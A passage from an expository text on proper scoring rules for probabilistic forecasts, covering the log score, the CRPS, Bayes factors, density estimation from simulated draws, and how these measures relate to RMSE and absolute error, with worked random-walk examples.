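The first integral, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of $G$, which is the expected score of the ideal forecast. The second is the excess score, or the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of $F$ from $G$. It is the average, over outcomes from $G$, of the log ratio of the true density to the forecast density.

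This divergence is never negative, which makes the log score proper. The proof takes one line. Since $\log x\le x-1$ for every positive $x$,

$$-\int g\log\frac{g}{f}\,dx=\int g\log\frac{f}{g}\,dx\;\le\;\int g\left(\frac fg-1\right)dx\;\le\;0.$$

The first inequality is an equality only where $f=g$, so the score is strictly proper.

For an ideal normal forecast the expected score is $\log\sigma+1.419$. In the random walk, $\sigma=\sqrt h$, so this is 1.42 at one step, 2.11 at four and 2.81 at sixteen. Each fourfold increase in the horizon adds 0.693. If the truth is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the excess score of a normal forecast is

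$$\log\frac{\sigma}{s}+\frac{s^2+(m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac12.$$

The forecaster whose data arrive one step late has an average excess score of 0.347 at one step, so the geometric mean of the ideal forecaster's densities is 1.41 times hers. The forecaster who uses variance 1 at every horizon has the correct mean at four steps but half the correct standard deviation, and her excess score is 0.807. If she had used twice the correct standard deviation, it would have been 0.318. The log score therefore penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence by the same factor.

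The excess log score also limits how wrong a forecaster's probabilities can be. An inequality cited in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2016) implies that, if the excess is $D$, no event's forecast probability differs from its true probability by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$. With an excess of 0.02, for example, every forecast probability is within 0.1 of the truth. Nearly correct probabilities don't guarantee a small excess, however. A forecaster can be almost exactly right about the probability of every event and still have an infinite excess score if she gives zero density to some rare outcomes that can occur.

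The log score also has a gambling interpretation, which Gneiting and Raftery mention. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds on several ranges of outcomes, and the odds are fair according to his own forecast. A gambler divides all her money among the ranges in proportion to her probabilities. If she gave the winning range probability $p$ and he gave it $q$, her money is multiplied by $p/q$. The logarithm of this factor is the difference between their log scores, so the average difference is the rate at which her wealth grows.

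### Only the density at the outcome counts

The log score is *local*, meaning it depends only on the forecast's density at the outcome. Suppose two forecasters both give a density of 0.1 per degree to a temperature of 20°C. One puts the rest of her probability between 15 and 25 degrees, and the other puts most of his near 40. If the temperature is 20, their log scores are equal, although a distance-based measure such as the CRPS would favour the first forecaster.

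Statisticians disagree about whether this is desirable. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that we should judge a scientist's conclusions by "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value". On this view, probabilities for things that did not happen are irrelevant. Gneiting and Raftery call the claim debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have wanted credit for near misses. Krüger and colleagues think the choice is subjective. It should depend on what the forecast is for. A flood planner who prepared for a river level of 5.1 metres loses little if the river reaches 5.0 metres, but someone comparing two scientific theories may have no reason to value near misses.

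Anyone who does want a local score has essentially no other choice. Bernardo showed that, under regularity conditions, every proper score that uses only the density at the outcome is a positive multiple of the log score, plus a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. The reason is easiest to see with a finite list of possible outcomes. Let $s(p)$ be the penalty when the forecaster gave probability $p$ to what happened. If her beliefs are $q_1,\dots,q_n$, she chooses her reported probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ to minimise

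$$\sum_i q_i\,s(p_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i p_i=1.$$

At the best report, she can't gain by moving a little probability from one outcome to another, so $q_i\,s'(p_i)$ must be the same for every $i$. Propriety requires the best report to match her beliefs, so $q_i\,s'(q_i)$ must be the same for every $i$. With three or more outcomes, one of her probabilities can stay fixed while the others vary, so $x\,s'(x)$ must equal the same constant for all $x$. Therefore $s(x)$ must be a multiple of $\log x$ plus a constant.

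The argument fails when there are only two outcomes, as *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) points out. The condition then requires only that $x\,s'(x)$ take the same value at $q$ and $1-q$. The Brier score satisfies this, since $s(p)=(1-p)^2$ gives $x\,s'(x)=-2x(1-x)$.

Other proper scores become available if we relax locality slightly. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) studies scores that use the density and a fixed number of its derivatives at the outcome. The best-known example is the Hyvärinen score, which uses the first two derivatives of the log density:

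$$(\log f)''(y)+\tfrac12\bigl[(\log f)'(y)\bigr]^2.$$

Multiplying $f$ by a constant adds a constant to $\log f$, which leaves the derivatives of $\log f$ unchanged. The Hyvärinen score therefore works for models that give the density only up to an unknown constant, as many complex models do. The log score requires that constant, which can take too much computation to be practical.

### Changing units and scales

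Suppose we re-express the outcome as $w=T(y)$, where $T$ is smooth and strictly increasing or decreasing, for example by converting metres to centimetres or prices to log prices. We re-express each forecast in the same way. Probability stays the same, but the transformation stretches or compresses the intervals that contain it, so the new density is $f(y)/|T'(y)|$. The new log score is

$$-\log f(y)+\log|T'(y)|.$$

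The added term depends on the outcome and the transformation but not on the forecast, so it cancels when forecasters are compared. If two analysts score the same income forecasts, one in dollars and the other in log dollars, they will find the same difference between forecasters on every case.

The level of the score does change with the units. Converting metres to centimetres divides every density by 100 and adds 4.61 to every log score. A log score can therefore be negative, as the rival's was, and a score of zero only means that the density was 1 in the chosen units.

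Percentage differences between log scores are therefore meaningless. At one step, the late-data forecaster has an expected log score of 1.766, which is 24% higher than the ideal 1.419. If we convert the walk from metres to centimetres, the scores become 6.371 and 6.024, and the percentage gap shrinks to 6% although the absolute difference is still 0.347.

The shift in level can also cause mistakes when one model forecasts a price and another forecasts its logarithm. Their densities are on different scales, so we have to convert one before comparing them. If the price turns out to be 50, we must add $\log 50$, or 3.91, to the second model's log score. Without this correction, the model for log prices has a large advantage unrelated to skill.

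### One-step forecasts and Bayes factors

Economists usually meet the predictive likelihood in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian model has unknown parameters $\theta$, and a probability distribution describes what the modeller believes about them. Before the data this distribution is the prior, and after the data it is the posterior. The one-step predictive density averages over the posterior:

$$p(y_{t+1}\mid y_1,\dots,y_t)=\int p(y_{t+1}\mid\theta,y_1,\dots,y_t)\;p(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_t)\,d\theta.$$

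This averaging, called integrating out the parameters, makes the forecast reflect uncertainty about $\theta$ as well as about the next shock. Suppose a forecaster knows that the steps of a random walk have variance 1 but suspects a constant drift. If she starts with a flat prior on the drift and observes $n$ steps, her posterior for the drift has variance $1/n$. Her one-step forecast then has variance $1+1/n$, which is 1.25 after four steps.

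The predictive likelihoods of successive one-step forecasts multiply to the density of the whole data set:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid M)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},M).$$

This is the chain rule of probability, applied to a model $M$. The left-hand side is the *marginal likelihood*, the likelihood of the data averaged over the prior, which Bayesians use to compare models. Taking logarithms shows that the sum of a model's one-step log scores is minus its log marginal likelihood.

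The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*, the number by which the data multiply the odds of one model against the other. The difference between two models' summed log scores is therefore a log Bayes factor. Pajor, Osiewalski and colleagues (2024) set out this identity in *Bayesian ex Post Evaluation of Recursive Multi-Step-Ahead Density Prediction*, citing Geweke and Amisano (2010). If model A's average log score over 40 quarters is 0.1 lower than model B's, the sums differ by 4, and the Bayes factor in favor of A is $e^4$, or about 55. Someone who began with even odds should now give A a probability of 98%.

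That probability assumes that one of the two models is true. If both are wrong, the odds will typically still move towards near-certainty as data accumulate, favouring the model with the smaller average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. The Bayes factor also depends on the priors, particularly through the first few forecasts, which rest on little data. Evaluators often treat the first $T$ observations as a training sample and sum the scores only from $T+1$ onwards. Pajor and colleagues call the resulting ratio a predictive Bayes factor, which updates the odds as they stood at time $T$.

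The sum can also be useful to forecasters who aren't Bayesian. Gneiting and Raftery note that the log Bayes factor can compare any forecasting rules that supply densities. They also describe a result by the statistician Philip Dawid for forecasters who plug in the maximum likelihood estimate at each date instead of averaging over a posterior. As the sample grows, the ratio of the plug-in sum of scores to the Bayesian sum tends to 1. Because the sums themselves keep growing, this can happen without their difference vanishing, and the Bayes factor depends on the difference.

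The identity holds only for one-step forecasts. Pajor and colleagues point out that an average of log scores at a longer horizon has no direct Bayesian interpretation.

### Estimating the density from simulated draws

A set of draws has no density, so an evaluator who has only a simulated forecast must first estimate one. This problem is common in Bayesian forecasting, where modellers typically generate thousands of draws by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method whose successive draws depend on each other. Krüger and colleagues compared several solutions and asked whether each is *consistent*, meaning that its excess score relative to the exact forecast distribution goes to zero as the number of draws grows.

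The best solution is available when the model's density is known once its parameters are fixed. For each parameter draw $\theta_i$, we compute the density at the outcome and then average:

$$\hat f(y)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m f(y\mid\theta_i).$$

*Predictive likelihood comparisons with DSGE and DSGE-VAR models* (Warne, Coenen and Christoffel, 2013) uses Monte Carlo averaging over posterior draws to compare euro area models. For forecasts several steps ahead, Pajor and colleagues also simulate the steps in between, then average the density of the last step given each simulated path.

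To score a forecast that combines several parameter draws, we must average their densities at the outcome before taking the logarithm. Suppose there are two draws, both with mean 0, one with standard deviation 1 and the other with 3. If the outcome is 4, the densities are 0.0001 and 0.0547. Their average is 0.0274, which gives a log score of 3.60. Averaging the two log scores instead would give 5.91, which is not the score of the combined forecast.

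Almost all of the average in this example comes from the draw with the larger standard deviation, which also shows a weakness of the method. If only one draw in a thousand had such a large standard deviation, a short simulation might miss it and greatly underestimate the density in the tails. Krüger and colleagues could prove consistency under the log score only for forecasts confined to a bounded interval, with a continuous density that is positive throughout the interval. They suspect weaker conditions would be enough.

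A simpler solution is to fit a normal distribution to the mean and standard deviation of the draws. The log score then ranks forecasters exactly as the *Dawid–Sebastiani score* does, which is

$$\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

That score is proper but not strictly proper, because it uses only the forecast's mean and variance. This matters little if those are what the evaluator cares about, but the normal approximation can be badly wrong in the tails. For example, a forecast might follow Student's $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the outcome is 6, the exact log score is 8.41, but the normal approximation gives a worse score of 18.92 because it ignores the forecast's heavy tails.

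When the model's density is not available, evaluators often use a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every draw and averages the bumps. Each bump is usually a normal density, whose standard deviation $b$ is called the *bandwidth*. Krüger and colleagues set it to about $1.06\,\hat\sigma\,m^{-1/5}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $m$ draws, so 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution give a bandwidth of about 0.27.

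The kernel estimate is good near the centre, where many bumps overlap. Beyond the outermost draw, it depends almost entirely on the edge of a single bump. Suppose the largest of the 1,000 draws is 3.2 and the outcome is 4. The exact log score is 8.9, but the kernel estimate gives about 11, and halving the bandwidth raises that to about 24. Jordan and colleagues warn of this sensitivity. It is particularly troublesome because outcomes in the tails have the largest effect on the average score.

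Krüger and colleagues measured these errors in a simulation with correlated draws, where the exact forecast distribution was a Student's $t$ with 14 degrees of freedom. The kernel estimate's accuracy under the log score varied widely across 1,000 repetitions, even with large samples. Averaging the densities from 50 parameter draws gave a lower median error than a kernel estimate from 20,000 draws. They then scored 74 quarterly forecasts of US economic growth, rerunning the simulation with 16 random seeds. Averaging densities again gave the most stable scores, while the kernel estimate's scores varied a lot between seeds when there were few draws.

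If an evaluator has only the draws and not the model, a ranking by log score may reflect the bandwidth used to estimate the density as much as the forecasts, so it is worth repeating the calculation with several bandwidths before trusting the result.

### Zero densities and spikes

If the outcome falls where the forecast density is zero, the log score is infinite. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly between 0 and 10 gets an infinite penalty when the outcome is 10.1, and her average score stays infinite however well she forecasts afterwards. This is fair if she really believed the outcome was impossible, but zeros often come from an empty histogram bin or a simulation that was too short.

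Capping the penalty would make the score improper, as it did in FluSight, but the forecaster can protect herself by mixing a small amount of a very wide distribution into her forecast. If the wide distribution has weight 1%, it raises her penalty by at most $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01, on any outcome, and her penalty is finite wherever the wide density is positive.

Narrow spikes cause the opposite problem, because the log score assumes that outcomes are continuous but recorded data are rounded. Suppose a weather station reports temperatures to the nearest 0.1 degrees. A forecaster can take the probability she would have spread over each 0.1-degree interval and squeeze it into a spike 0.001 degrees wide around the value reported for that interval. Her density at every possible report is then 100 times higher, and her log score improves by 4.61 in every case, although she knows nothing more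 about the weather. With narrower spikes she could improve it without limit.

Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 contest, the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge. Values that recur exactly, such as an unchanged central bank interest rate, create the same opportunity. The problem can also arise by accident, since a flexible model trained to minimise the log score may learn to put spikes on common values.

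The remedy is to score probabilities instead of densities wherever outcomes are discrete. For data rounded to the nearest $\delta$, the score becomes

$$-\log\left[F\!\left(y+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)-F\!\left(y-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)\right],$$

and squeezing probability within an interval no longer helps. When only some values repeat, we can use probabilities for those and densities for the rest. On a dry day, the previous section's rainfall forecast, with its 60% chance of no rain, scores $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51. On a day with 5 mm of rain its density is $0.4\,e^{-1}/5$, or 0.029 per mm, and it scores 3.53. The gap between these two scores depends on the units of rainfall, so it can't show on which day the forecast did better. Comparisons between forecasters on the same day remain valid, provided that everyone treats zero as a separate outcome.

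## How the two scores relate to RMSE and absolute error

Many forecast comparisons report measures made for point forecasts beside the CRPS or the log score. Vercellino (2026), in *Flowz*, for example, compares models of US share prices mainly on the CRPS, but also gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE) of each forecast's mean. For point forecasts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_n$, these are

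$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i-y_i)^2},\qquad \mathrm{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|x_i-y_i|.$$

The RMSE takes the square root after averaging the squared errors, which matters when a table pools several horizons. The RMSE and the absolute error are both in the units of the data, and lower is better. The CRPS generalises the absolute error, and the log score of a normal forecast is a rescaled squared error plus a term for the spread.

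### Squared error rewards the mean, absolute error the median

If the outcome has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the expected squared error of a point forecast $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}(x-Y)^2=(x-m)^2+s^2,$$

so the best report is the mean. Absolute error is twice the pinball loss at the 50% level, so its best report is the median.

Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls an error measure *consistent* for a feature of the distribution if no point forecast has a lower expected error than that feature. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. He notes that businesses also widely use the absolute percentage error, and the forecast that minimizes its expected value is usually neither the mean nor the median.

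Gneiting also simulated what happens when a forecast is scored with an error measure that doesn't suit it. The outcomes were daily values of a volatile asset, each the square of a normal variable whose variance changed from day to day. A "statistician" who knew each day's variance forecast the true mean, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the statistician had the lower mean squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had the lower MAE (0.96 against 0.97). Each day's distribution is so skewed that its median is only 0.455 times its mean, so the statistician's forecasts were much too high to minimize MAE. Forecasting the median would have cut her MAE to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a point forecast should either announce the error measure beforehand or ask for a specific feature of the distribution, such as the mean.

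We can also use these measures to score a whole distribution. Lerch and colleagues explain that a consistent measure becomes a proper score when we apply it to the matching feature of the forecast, which is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. Neither score is strictly proper, because each depends on only one number from the distribution. In the random walk, the forecaster who uses variance 1 at every horizon has the same four-step mean as the ideal forecaster. Both have an RMSE of 2 and an MAE of 1.60, although her stated variance is far too small.

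Applied studies often use the mean for both measures, according to *Prediction scores*, a guide in the documentation of the R package inlabru. This makes the absolute error improper if the distribution is skewed. Suppose the outcome is exponential with mean 1, so that its median is 0.693. A forecaster who reports this distribution has an expected absolute error of 0.736 when we score her mean. She could lower it to 0.693 by reporting a wrong distribution whose mean is 0.693. Vercellino's MAE also uses means. This makes no difference for his baseline models, whose forecasts are normal on the scale he scores, but it could put his new method at a disadvantage wherever its forecasts are skewed.

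### The CRPS as a generalised absolute error

The CRPS of a point forecast $x$ is its absolute error, $|x-y|$, because a single value has no spread to subtract. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the CRPS as a direct way of comparing point forecasts with distributions, and scores for both can go in the same table. The log score can't be used this way because a point forecast has no density.

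For an ideal normal forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$, the three measures have different expected values:

| Measure | Expected value |
|---|---|
| RMSE of the mean | $\sigma$ |
| MAE of the median | $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.798\,\sigma$ |
| CRPS of the distribution | $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}\approx0.564\,\sigma$ |

For the ideal forecast, the MAE is $\sqrt2$ times the expected CRPS. The MAE is the average distance from the outcome to the centre of the distribution, and the difference between outcome and centre has standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected CRPS is half the average distance between two independent draws, whose difference has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. The average distance between draws is therefore $\sqrt2$ times the MAE, and half of it, the expected CRPS, is the MAE divided by $\sqrt2$.

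The factor depends on the shape of the distribution. It is 1.5 for a uniform distribution and 1.39 for an exponential one. It can't exceed 2, because the average distance from the outcome to a random draw is at least the average distance to the median. A fair coin, coded as 0 and 1, reaches this limit, with an MAE of 0.5 and an expected CRPS of 0.25.

### Comparing point forecasts with distributions fairly

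For an ideal normal forecast, reporting the distribution instead of its median lowers the expected CRPS by 29%, even though the forecaster knows nothing more. A forecaster's CRPS may therefore be lower than a rival's absolute error only because the rival couldn't state any uncertainty.

For example, suppose two forecasters predict a random walk. The first knows the current value but reports only a point forecast. The second gets her data one step late but reports her full predictive distribution. At one step ahead, both have an expected CRPS of 0.798. At four steps, the second forecaster's is lower, 1.26 compared with 1.60, although she knows less.

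The same difficulty arises with real data in *Bayesian inference of quasi-linear radial diffusion parameters*, a 2020 paper that models particles in the Earth's radiation belts using observations from the Van Allen Probes satellites. Its probabilistic model had a mean CRPS of 0.429, and the deterministic version had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.499. The paper concludes that the probabilistic treatment improved performance, which is true for anyone who will use the distribution. But the improvement is 14%, about half of what an ideal normal forecast gains by including its uncertainty. If the probabilistic forecasts were normal and calibrated, their medians would have had an MAE of about 0.61, worse than the deterministic model's.

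One fair alternative is to compare point forecasts with point forecasts. *Evaluation of forecasts by a global data-driven weather model* (2023) reduces distributions to their medians before comparing them with point forecasts. In the random walk at four steps, this gives an MAE of 1.78 for the forecaster with late data and 1.60 for the better-informed forecaster, who therefore ranks first.

The other option is to turn every point forecast into a distribution. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) does this for weather models. The researchers were concerned that RMSE favours AI models, because developers can train those models to minimise squared error but can't do the same with physics-based ones. Their method takes the point forecasts and outcomes from the evaluation period and finds the distributions with the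 lowest average CRPS, subject only to the constraint that a higher point forecast must not receive a lower quantile at any level. They call this average the *potential CRPS*.

In a test on 10,000 simulated outcomes from skewed distributions, forecasting the mean gave the best RMSE (7.58, against 7.75 for the median), and forecasting the median gave the best MAE (5.00, against 5.09 for the mean). The potential CRPS was 3.52 for both, and also for forecasting the 90% quantile, which had an RMSE of 12.46. The three scores were equal because the conversion uses only the order in which a point forecast ranks the cases, and all three forecasts ranked them the same way.

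This makes the potential CRPS a measure of the information in a forecast, not of its accuracy as issued. A temperature forecast that is always ten degrees too high scores as well as the corrected version. The conversion also uses the outcomes it is then scored on, so comparing the result with the CRPS of distributions issued in advance is slightly unfair, though the difference may be small in practice. For the main physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF, the potential CRPS was close to the actual CRPS of the centre's ensemble, though slightly better at one day ahead and worse at seven and ten days. When the models started from the same initial conditions, the AI model GraphCast had a better potential CRPS than the physics-based model for pressure, temperature and wind at every horizon tested, from one to ten days. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather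 Models for Extreme Events* (2026) extends the approach to extreme weather.

### The log score as a scaled squared error

Suppose a forecaster issues normal distributions that all have the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Her average log score is

$$\log\sigma+\tfrac12\log2\pi+\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{2\sigma^2},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of her means, the square of her RMSE. If every forecaster uses the same $\sigma$, only the last term differs between them, so the log score ranks them exactly as the MSE does. This holds even if $\sigma$ is wrong, although its value affects the size of the gaps. With MSEs of 4 and 5, two forecasters differ by 0.5 when $\sigma=1$ and by 0.125 when $\sigma=2$.

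Now let each forecaster have the constant variance that gives her the best average score. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives $\sigma^2=\mathrm{MSE}$, and the average becomes

$$\log\mathrm{RMSE}+\tfrac12\log2\pi+\tfrac12\;\approx\;\log\mathrm{RMSE}+1.419.$$

The log score again gives the same ranking as RMSE, and a 10% lower RMSE improves it by 0.105. A forecaster can only know this variance in hindsight, so in a real comparison the log score also depends on how well she estimated it beforehand. But for models with normal forecasts and a well-estimated constant variance, the log score adds little to the RMSE.

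The log score becomes more informative when the variance changes from case to case. The average is then

$$\tfrac12\log2\pi+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\log\sigma_i+\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right],$$

so the score divides each squared error by the variance that the forecaster stated for that case. Suppose she forecasts wind speed with a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 5 on stormy ones. An error of 3 adds 4.5 to her penalty on a calm day but only 0.18 on a stormy day. In the MSE, it counts as 9 on either day. The lower penalty isn't free, because the $\log\sigma_i$ term adds 1.61 on every stormy day, however small the error.

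Without that logarithm, she could bring her score as close to zero as she liked by stating a large enough variance. The lecture slides *Forecast evaluation II* (Thorarinsdottir, 2021) give the squared error divided by the stated variance as an example of a score that may encourage this kind of hedging, and add the logarithm of the variance to make the score proper.

### The Dawid–Sebastiani score

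The result is the Dawid–Sebastiani score from the previous section, $\log\sigma^2+(y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of a forecast distribution of any shape. For a normal forecast, it equals twice the log score, minus $\log 2\pi$. The score is named after Dawid and Sebastiani, whose *Coherent dispersion criteria for optimal experimental design* (1999) studied criteria that depend only on variances and covariances.

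The score is proper for any distribution with a finite mean and variance. If the outcome has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the expected score is

$$\log\sigma^2+\frac{s^2+(m-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The best $\mu$ is $m$. This leaves $\log\sigma^2+s^2/\sigma^2$, which is lowest at $\sigma^2=s^2$. The argument does not require the outcome or the forecast to be normal.

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, in *Verification*, suggest using the Dawid–Sebastiani score in place of the log score for ensembles. For the three draws 1, 2 and 4 from the earlier example, the mean is 2.33 and the variance is 1.56, so an outcome of 3 scores 0.73.

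The disadvantage is that two forecasts with the same mean and variance always get the same score, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) also notes. Suppose a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a forecaster reports a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. She gives a 16% probability to negative waiting times, yet her expected Dawid–Sebastiani score is 1, the same as the ideal forecaster's. The log score does distinguish them, with an expected value of 1.42 for her and 1 for the ideal forecaster.

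### Three forecasters and three winners

Suppose three forecasters issue normal distributions for a random walk four steps ahead. Anna knows the current value, Ben's data are one step old and Carla's are two steps old. Each centres the forecast on the latest value available. Carla states the correct standard deviation for what she knows, while Ben's is too small and Anna's is much too small. Their expected scores are:

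| Forecaster | Stated standard deviation | RMSE | MAE | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.50 | **2.00** | **1.60** | 1.36 | 8.23 |
| Ben | 1.50 | 2.24 | 1.78 | **1.30** | 2.44 |
| Carla | 2.45 | 2.45 | 1.95 | 1.38 | **2.31** |

The RMSE and MAE columns show that Anna's forecast has the best centre, because her data are the most recent. Someone who needs only a single number should use her forecast. None of the forecasts is biased, so each forecaster's RMSE is also the standard deviation they should have stated. Anna's stated standard deviation is only a quarter of her RMSE. If she stated 2 instead, she would be the ideal forecaster and have the best score in every column, with a CRPS of 1.13 and a log score of 2.11. A good RMSE with a poor log score can therefore indicate a forecast worth correcting.

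The CRPS column shows how far each distribution lies from the outcome on average, in the units of the walk. Ben has the lowest CRPS because his centre is better than Carla's and his spread is less wrong than Anna's. Anna's CRPS is still lower than her MAE, so her distribution scores better than her point forecast alone, even though its spread is badly understated.

The log score column shows how much density each forecaster placed on what happened. Carla scores best although her centre is the worst, and Anna scores far worse. Nearly all of Anna's penalty comes from dividing her squared errors by a variance that is sixteen times too small. That is a serious warning for anyone who plans to use her stated probabilities directly, for example to set a reserve against large losses.

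The table gives expected scores, but a limited sample can also make the measures disagree. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated normal outcomes and fitted four types of distribution to past data. With 1,000 cases, the log-normal forecasts had the best MAE and CRPS of the fitted types, while the log score correctly ranked the normal forecasts first. With a million cases, all three measures ranked the normal forecasts first among the fitted types.

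## When the two scores rank forecasters differently

In the last example, Ben had the best CRPS and Carla had the best log score. Propriety allows this because it guarantees only that the ideal forecast ranks first. Conflicts between the scores follow a pattern that is easiest to see at a single horizon. Averaging over horizons can create further conflicts.

### When all proper scores agree

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2014) gives three conditions under which every proper score ranks two forecasters in the same order, in expectation. Their information is nested, meaning that one forecaster knows everything the other knows plus something useful; both use correct models; and neither has any error in the estimated parameters.

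Under these conditions, each forecaster issues the ideal forecast for what she knows. Given the better-informed forecaster's information, the outcome follows her forecast distribution, so no other forecast, including her rival's, has a better expected score. This argument uses only propriety, so it applies to every proper score. For example, the random-walk forecaster whose data arrive one step late has a worse expected CRPS and a worse expected log score than the ideal forecaster.

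If any of the conditions fails, the order can depend on the score. To show this for nested information, Patton uses a quantity that depends on two signals plus standard normal noise. One signal is a coin flip that moves the outcome up or down by 1. The other is a crisis, which has a 5% chance of happening and lowers the outcome by 5. One forecaster sees only the coin flip and the other sees only whether there is a crisis. Patton compares their point forecasts of the mean and finds that the order depends on the error measure. If the crisis lowers the outcome by 10 instead, the CRPS and the log score also disagree about their distributions:

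| What the forecaster sees | Expected CRPS | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip only | 0.986 | **1.617** |
| Crisis only | **0.807** | 1.756 |

Both forecasters issue the ideal distribution for what they know. The one who sees only the coin flip always gives a crisis a 5% chance. When a crisis comes, this adds $-\log 0.05$, or about 3, to her log score regardless of the crisis's depth, but her CRPS gets worse as the crisis deepens. With a crisis of depth 5, she has the better expected value on both scores.

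Patton also simulated a more realistic case, with 10,000 daily returns designed to resemble US stocks. Volatility changed over time, and the returns had heavy tails and a skew towards losses. One forecast was a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance estimated from the past 100 days. The other was simply the empirical distribution of those 100 returns. The normal forecast has the wrong shape, while the empirical one can take any shape but is noisier. Patton scored both with the threshold-weighted CRPS, using the weight

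$$w(x)=\lambda\,\Phi(x)+(1-\lambda)\,(1-\Phi(x)).$$

Most of the weight is on losses at $\lambda=0$ and on gains at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=0.5$ the weight is constant, so the ranking is the same as under the ordinary CRPS. The empirical distribution had the better average score for $\lambda$ below about 0.25, and the normal distribution did above that. Every version is strictly proper, yet even two members of the CRPS family can rank forecasts differently. Patton concludes that anyone who commissions forecasts should announce the exact score in advance. Asking for "the distribution" is not enough, because a forecaster with an imperfect model has to decide which errors to avoid.

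### Half the true spread or twice

In the simplest case where the CRPS and the log score rank two forecasters differently, the forecasters get only the spread wrong. Suppose the outcome has a standard normal distribution. Forecasters A and B both issue normal distributions with the correct mean of 0, but A's standard deviation is 0.5 and B's is 2.

| Forecaster | Stated standard deviation | RMSE | Expected CRPS | Expected log score |
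|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 0.564 | 1.419 |
| A | 0.5 | 1 | **0.610** | 2.226 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.656 | **1.737** |

A has the better CRPS and B has the better log score. They tie on RMSE.

For a general formula, let the true standard deviation be $s$ and the stated one $cs$. The difference between a draw from the forecast and the outcome is then normal with variance $s^2(1+c^2)$, and the distance form of the CRPS gives

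$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{CRPS}]=\frac{s}{\sqrt\pi}\Bigl[\sqrt{2(1+c^2)}-c\Bigr].$$

Subtracting the value at $c=1$ leaves the excess CRPS, $D(c)$. The excess log score, $K(c)$, follows from the earlier formula for normal forecasts, with the correct mean and $\sigma=cs$:

$$D(c)=\frac{s}{\sqrt\pi}\Bigl[\sqrt{2(1+c^2)}-1-c\Bigr],\qquad K(c)=\log c+\frac{1}{2c^2}-\frac12.$$

Replacing $c$ with $1/c$ in the first formula shows that $D(1/c)=D(c)/c$. A forecaster who overstates the spread by a factor $c$ therefore has exactly $c$ times the excess CRPS of one who understates it by the same factor. For the log score,

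$$K(1/c)-K(c)=\tfrac12\bigl(c^2-c^{-2}\bigr)-2\log c,$$

which is positive for every $c$ above 1, so the understated spread always has the larger excess. The two scores therefore disagree whatever the factor is, although for small errors the disagreement is slight:

| Stated spread ÷ true spread | Excess CRPS ($s=1$) | Excess log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.117 | 6.114 |
| 1/2 | 0.046 | 0.807 |
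| 4/5 | 0.006 | 0.058 |
| 5/4 | 0.008 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 0.469 | 0.918 |

The two scores differ most when the stated spread is far too small or far too large. As the stated spread shrinks to zero, the excess CRPS rises only to $0.234\,s$, the value for a point forecast of the mean, while the excess log score grows without limit, roughly as $1/(2c^2)$. As the stated spread grows, the excess CRPS increases in proportion to $c$, but the excess log score increases only as $\log c$.

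Moskaitis (2010), in *Choosing a scoring rule for verification of forecast probability distributions*, plotted both expected scores for normal forecasts with a range of means and variances. The plots looked similar where the stated variance was too large and very different where it was too small. He argues that the log score best suits applications where it is most important not to understate the variance.

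### The same winners by different margins

The two scores rarely rank A and B differently in individual cases. A has the better log score whenever the outcome is within 0.86 of the centre, and the better CRPS whenever it is within 0.89. About 2% of outcomes fall between these limits. Under either score, A scores better slightly more than 60% of the time.

The rankings differ because the margins do. Compare an outcome at the centre, where A wins, with an outcome of 3, where B wins:

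| Outcome | A's CRPS | B's CRPS | A's log score | B's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 1.99 | 18.23 | 2.74 |

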